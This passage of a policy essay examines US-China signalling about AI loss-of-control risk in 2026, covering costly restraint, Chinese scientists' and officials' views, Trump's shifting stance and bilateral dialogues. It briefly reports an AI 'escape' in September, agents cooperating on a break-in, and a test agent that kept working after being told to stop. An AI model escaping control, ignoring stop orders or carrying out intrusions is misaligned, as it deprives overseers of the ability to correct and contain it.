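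*Costly restraint* by the sender attacks the problem of motive. A state that only wants to hold its rival back has little reason to give up much itself, so giving up a lot is evidence that it fears the accident. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts the political scientist James Fearon's models of such signals to AI. In its games, a state that is far ahead tries to show that it would not use its advantage to dominate another, which is a different promise from stopping for safety, but a state could pay for either promise in the same four ways:

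- *Sunk costs* are paid at once and are lost whatever happens, such as the cost of dismantling a data centre.
- *Tying hands* costs nothing unless the sender breaks its word, as when a president makes a public promise he would be embarrassed to abandon.
- *Installment costs* continue over time. The sender might leave expensive chips idle month after month.
- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later by behaving as promised.

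The pauses of 2026 were a modest signal by this standard. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Center for American Progress notes that both had largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards and neither had adopted a formal pause. After the September escape, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

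The companies lost time and money by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence than an essay. But a company with a leak would stop to repair it whether or not the technology could be controlled in the long run, and restarting suggests that it thought the repair had worked. Foreigners also had no way to check that the training had stopped. And because companies made the decision, a Chinese official could learn little from it about what Washington believed.

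A long halt ordered by the American government would be far more convincing, especially if Chinese inspectors could confirm it, but Washington would risk being overtaken by the leader it was trying to restrain. Lifting the chip restrictions would remove the most obvious selfish motive for the warning, but it would also give that leader more computing power for the dangerous project. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing. American officials have no easy answer, because the concessions that would make their warning most believable are also the most useful to a leader who ignores it.

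### How a warning can speed up the race

Evidence that a system is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. A general who reads about 700 agents working together on a break-in learns that American agents can do this, and he may want similar agents.

Under the earlier formula for risk thresholds, a warning can backfire even if insiders believe it. An officer who values going without the project at 0.9 accepts a risk of up to 10%, and he thinks the real risk is 5%. A detailed foreign warning convinces him that the risk is 20%, but also that the rival's AI is much stronger than he had thought, so going without a similar system is now worth only 0.7 to him. His threshold rises to 30%, and he supports the project more firmly than before because its advantage over stopping has grown from 0.05 (0.95 against 0.90) to 0.10 (0.80 against 0.70).

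Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, reasoned somewhat like this in September. In The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he suggested that Chinese models may be too weak to show the risks the Americans describe, and that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too. He added that development and risk had to be balanced. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so he had a commercial reason to recommend more development. But the argument can also appeal to people without that motive, because it lets them take the American warnings seriously and race anyway.

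News of a dangerous model can also give rivals a target. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Washington, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu told Elon Musk that China would have an equivalent before the end of the year. He might well have aimed for that anyway, because companies copy their strongest competitor whether or not anybody calls its product dangerous.

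Secrecy would not necessarily be safer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

A sender can reduce the danger by choosing evidence that shows a failure of control and little else. For example, a test in which an agent keeps working on an easy task after being told to stop reveals nothing worth copying. AI scientists would understand why the failure matters, but generals might not, and a government that wanted to frighten them would be tempted to show them the hacking.

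## Scientists, officials and leaders in Beijing and Washington in 2026

By 2026 several of China's best-known AI scientists had been warning about loss of control for years, so no foreign government needed to alert them. In the United States, many of the people giving the warnings were building the technology themselves. Neither group could restrain anyone unless the leader, or somebody he depended on, listened. It also matters whether the leader is willing to take large risks or only thinks the danger is small.

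### Beijing's worried scientists

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025).

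Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences predicted in 2024 that a superintelligent system "will see humans as humans see ants". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. On the same panel Xue Lan, who runs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained more mildly that international agreements on AI are too fragmented. Xue has signed stronger statements, including a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

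All three have some access to the government. Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert committee that called for AI to stay under human control in its 2021 ethical norms. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has worked with them and knows the diplomats. But none of the four belongs to the Politburo, so they can only advise.

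The developers may have better access to China's leaders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing a model that shook financial markets in January 2025. He has also put his name to a paper calling the behaviour of AI agents untrustworthy, so he might be the most useful person in China for this purpose. Nobody outside those meetings knows whether he mentioned the danger.

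The scientists' main achievement so far is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in Paris in February 2025. Britain and the United States had set up government institutes to test advanced AI in late 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of AI safety, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The government picked none of the groups as the winner, and the association is instead a network of existing institutions.

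Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about the association and found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, a centre under the industry ministry, supports the semiconductor industry and does military work. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may be there to argue for development against the safety experts. They also think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

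The scientists got official standing by offering the government something it already wanted, much as Ovchinnikov got money for Soviet biology by offering a weapon. Unlike him, they seem sincere, but the arrangement limits them in a similar way, because the government can accept the place in the discussions that they offer and ignore their warning.

### What defence writers mean by losing control

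China's armed forces want AI mainly for its speed. Kitsch Liao told VOA that they hope to make decisions faster and act before an adversary can. Xi has repeatedly told them to accelerate what Chinese writers call "intelligentization", and wants them largely modernised by 2035.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese scholar of military technology, worries about the same speed in an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Fu Ying's centre. On the battlefield, he writes, AI makes weapons quicker and more precise, and the harm from a mistake is usually limited. When AI helps direct a whole theatre of war, events may move faster than commanders can follow, and an isolated incident may grow into a war. At the nuclear level, AI might help one side find the other's hidden missiles, which would tempt the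 weaker side to fire its missiles before it lost them.

Qi also doubts that keeping a human finger on the button is enough. Military systems use AI at many points, such as selecting the intelligence a commander sees, so a human decision may rest on a machine's error. He expects neither country to make concessions on its own, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

In most of this writing, "loss of control" means losing control of a war, but Yao and Zeng use it to mean losing control of the AI itself. A general who accepts Qi's argument might support a rule against automated missile launches and still want his country to have the most powerful AI in the world. He might even want it more, because a better system would make fewer errors. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the collection, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers that China and the United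 States share, but he places it among the non-military subjects, so officers reading him could conclude that runaway AI is not their responsibility.

Qi is an academic, and serving officers may think differently in private. After the purges they have little reason to say so.

### Does Xi believe it?

In a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In September he repeated the appeal at the White House while Trump resisted any curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

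Xi could have said all this for diplomatic reasons. The audience in Shanghai was international, China gains from looking more responsible than the United States, and a country that is behind benefits from rules that slow the country ahead. MIRI also selected its quotations to encourage people who want an agreement.

A call to keep AI under human control is ambiguous. It can come from a scientist who fears a runaway system or from an official who fears that a chatbot will criticise the party. China's early AI rules mostly addressed the official's concern. Its 2023 regulation of generative AI requires companies to assess safety, but mainly to prevent politically sensitive content, and the final version gave more weight to development than the draft had.

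Documents written for a Chinese audience are better evidence because they are less aimed at impressing foreigners. In July 2024 the Central Committee decided to establish a system for supervising AI safety, and listed it alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation covered jobs, privacy and international norms, which people can worry about without fearing that humans will lose control of AI. In a later *People's Daily* article, a senior official from Jiangsu province did call for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable. This is one provincial official's view, though the party's main newspaper published it.

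Binding rules on Chinese developers would be much stronger evidence than the Shanghai speech that Xi fears loss of control. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that he does. If a leader who feared it would give the speech 90% of the time, and one who did not would give it 60% of the time, the speech raises the observer's estimate to 60%. If a leader who feared it would also require independent control tests within two years 50% of the time, and one who did not would do so 10% of the time, the arrival of the tests would raise the estimate to about 88%. Their absence would lower it to about 45%, slightly below where it stood before the speech. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no such requirement. When Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre, praised China's regulation in Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), her examples were rules for humanlike AI and for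 agents. She named no rule that would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

Chinese officials have refused to slow development, but they may still take the danger seriously and think that it is far off, or that it lies in American laboratories. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, that China isn't betting on a breakthrough to human-level AI. Its strategic documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence, he writes, and the state concentrates on spreading existing AI through factories and public services. If he is right, China is running less risk than a country racing to build the most capable system possible. But Lu has some reason to describe his government's policy favorably, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the best American models.

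On this evidence, Xi does not seem inclined to gamble on AI, though he might if he thought the United States was about to win. For now, Chinese scientists can quote him when they warn about loss of control. A foreign government that tried to set them against him would struggle to find a disagreement between them beyond how fast to go, and the attempt would endanger the scientists.

### American warnings and Trump's replies

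In the United States the disagreement was public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the technology's dangers. In September Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, briefed Congress. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei when he called for a slowdown that month. These people would have risked prison in many of the regimes that earlier sections describe, but in the United States nobody could stop them from speaking. Their warnings are therefore a good test of what insiders can achieve by warning alone.

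At first they seemed to achieve nothing. In September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and said that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of those who did not want it to happen, possibly including China. Beijing had not appealed to his critics, but he could still link them to it. On 14 September he responded to the industry's leaders by writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Ten days later, before meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to a Bloomberg report repeated in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).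 He claimed that this was China's position too, but Xi asked him for safeguards that same day.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. He also promised that his government would never "stifle" AI. The next day his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

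Trump sounded different after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. In an interview broadcast on 8 November he said that he didn't "mind guardrails" and that he would work with Democrats on them. He added that he would not accept "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be careful". On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

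The timing suggests that voters did more than the AI companies' employees to change Trump's position. The employees gave their loudest warnings between July and September, and he dismissed them. He softened within days of losing an election in which voters of both parties had opposed the unlimited building of data centres. Many of those voters were worried about noise and pollution, not loss of control of AI. KJZZ also reports that a series of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Selectorate theory would predict that voters had more influence, since a president's party depends on millions of votes and a thousand engineers cast very few of them.

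The warnings may still have mattered indirectly, because Democrats who wanted to regulate AI could quote Hinton and the employees, and a president who has to negotiate with those Democrats needs an answer to the warnings. Some of the change was also smaller than it looked. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the president's officials were discussing guardrails with China while he rejected them in public.

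Trump's policy changed much less than his tone. In *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Lautier points to a December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Trump's AI adviser to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier complains that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not been written yet. Trump told Fox News that he was open to regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in military AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

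The engineers who signed the letter could also refuse to work on a project, which would give them more influence because an AI company can ignore its employees' opinions more easily than it can replace a thousand of them at once. But each engineer who refused would lose a very well-paid job and would achieve little unless most of the others refused too, which is the same problem that ten officers planning a coup face.

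Senior people in the industry kept warning about AI after the election. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He called for researchers to leave the "default path", but did not call for Meta, one of the companies in the AI race, to stop. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

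### Is Trump a gambler?

In the November interview, the journalist Ross Douthat reminded Trump that some industry leaders see a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity. According to Lautier, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was not as real as people claimed, and that the Justice Department could manage it.

One possibility is that he thinks the danger is small. If the industry's leaders are right, he would be mistaken, but he would not be knowingly taking a large risk. Evidence could change his mind, and it need not come through anyone who might betray him.

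The other reason, that China will build it regardless, would hold even if he believed the 10%. Suppose he values winning at 1, a halt by both countries at 0.9 and second place at 0.7. If he expects China to halt too, he accepts a risk of up to 10% from the American project, so at 10% he gains nothing by racing. If he expects China to continue whatever he does, he accepts up to 30%. The danger from China's project drops out of the comparison, because he faces it whether he races or not. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

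A careful president who distrusts China can therefore behave much like a reckless one. Persuading his advisers that AI is dangerous would affect only part of his reasoning. A Chinese halt that Americans could verify would affect the rest, lowering his threshold to 10% without anyone having to oppose him.

The theory of gambling for resurrection does not fit Trump well. It predicts that a leader in political trouble will take more risks, but he spoke more cautiously after his party's defeat. The election did not threaten his own office, however, since his term runs until January 2029 and the constitution bars him from being elected again. Nobody knows what he would do if he came to see winning the AI race as his only chance of a place in history.

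Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the senior official most involved in AI talks, is both cautious about AI and competitive with China. He has led the American effort to set up an incident channel with China, and the *Wall Street Journal* described a standing effort in the administration to monitor dangers that include runaway systems. He also takes a harder line on China than the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favours selling it American chips. Bessent regards American laboratories as the best defence against Chinese models, and said in November, "We must stay ahead." Chinese diplomats would be wrong to assume that the official most worried about AI also wants to slow down.

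### Talks between scientists

Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists and publish joint statements. In a statement from Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated action to stop uncontrolled AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Participants sign as individuals, as scientists did at Pugwash, but they publish their names.

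Fu Ying's centre has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The two sides have published three reports on terminology, which are useful because a term like "loss of control" can mean two things. Xiao, who has taken part in such talks, writes that experts on both sides share similar concerns whatever their politics, though the experts who attend year after year are probably the ones who agree most.

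In April 2026 three Americans made a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing specifically to discuss loss of control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, explained how to adapt the methods intelligence agencies use to spot an approaching war to detect early signs that an AI system is slipping out of control. Mark Beall, who once directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, one of the three people who studied the Chinese safety association, described technical ways to supervise systems too complex for people to monitor unaided. They spoke at two public forums and met privately with officials, researchers and company representatives.

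Kelly and colleagues came home convinced there was a basis for serious dialogue. They did not name the officials they met or report any disagreement, so readers cannot tell whether the officials were persuaded or just being polite. The visit came two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to begin government talks on AI, but the White House had already put AI on the agenda.

### Talks between governments

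The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI before Trump returned to office. Their agreements since then have been frequent and thin:

| Date | Meeting | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government talks on AI risks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to begin a new government dialogue on AI |
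| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An oral understanding on military decisions |

The Trump administration calls AI of any kind "super intelligence." Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

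If a Chinese system misbehaved on American networks, Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing directly, without going through the managers of the laboratory responsible. A government that used the channel to raise false alarms or embarrass its rival would soon lose trust.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this an important result of the trip. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

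The Chinese version was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

Bessent's sentence contains two different rules, one for "any" military decision and one for "major" actions. The first would change a great deal, because armies already let machines help with thousands of small decisions, but the second might change nothing. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets after a general has approved the attack would be allowed if only the operation needs approval. Qi's objection applies to both requirements, because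 a person who approves a machine's recommendation within a few seconds is involved without really deciding.

If both sides meant what Bessent said, the understanding extends the 2024 nuclear agreement to conventional weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has described a way to check whether the other complies. The understanding also doesn't limit the AI race. An AI system that improves itself in a civilian laboratory makes no military decisions, so such a project could escape human control without breaking the understanding.

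### Channels that go through the leaders

None of these contacts is an attempt to separate a leader from his insiders. Bessent speaks for Trump, and his Chinese counterparts speak for Xi. Yao and Xue publish their warnings under their own names, so Xi's officials can read them. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren published an account of their trip. They warn openly, without promising rewards or asking anyone to disobey.

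The channels depend on this openness, because either government can close them by refusing permission to travel. If American delegates began asking which Chinese scientists were unhappy with Xi, the scientists would stop coming.

Open agreements may still help cautious insiders. A Chinese engineer who thinks a system is unsafe can now object that Xi himself wants measures against loss of control, without mentioning an American. An American officer can already cite Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. An official who quotes his own leader takes a much smaller risk than one who quotes a foreign broadcast, but the leader's words have to cover the case. An officer in Beijing who objected to an automated weapon could cite Xi's general remarks on human control, but not the more specific rule Bessent described, because no Chinese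 statement contains it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the subjects. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding in both languages would give those officers something to cite.
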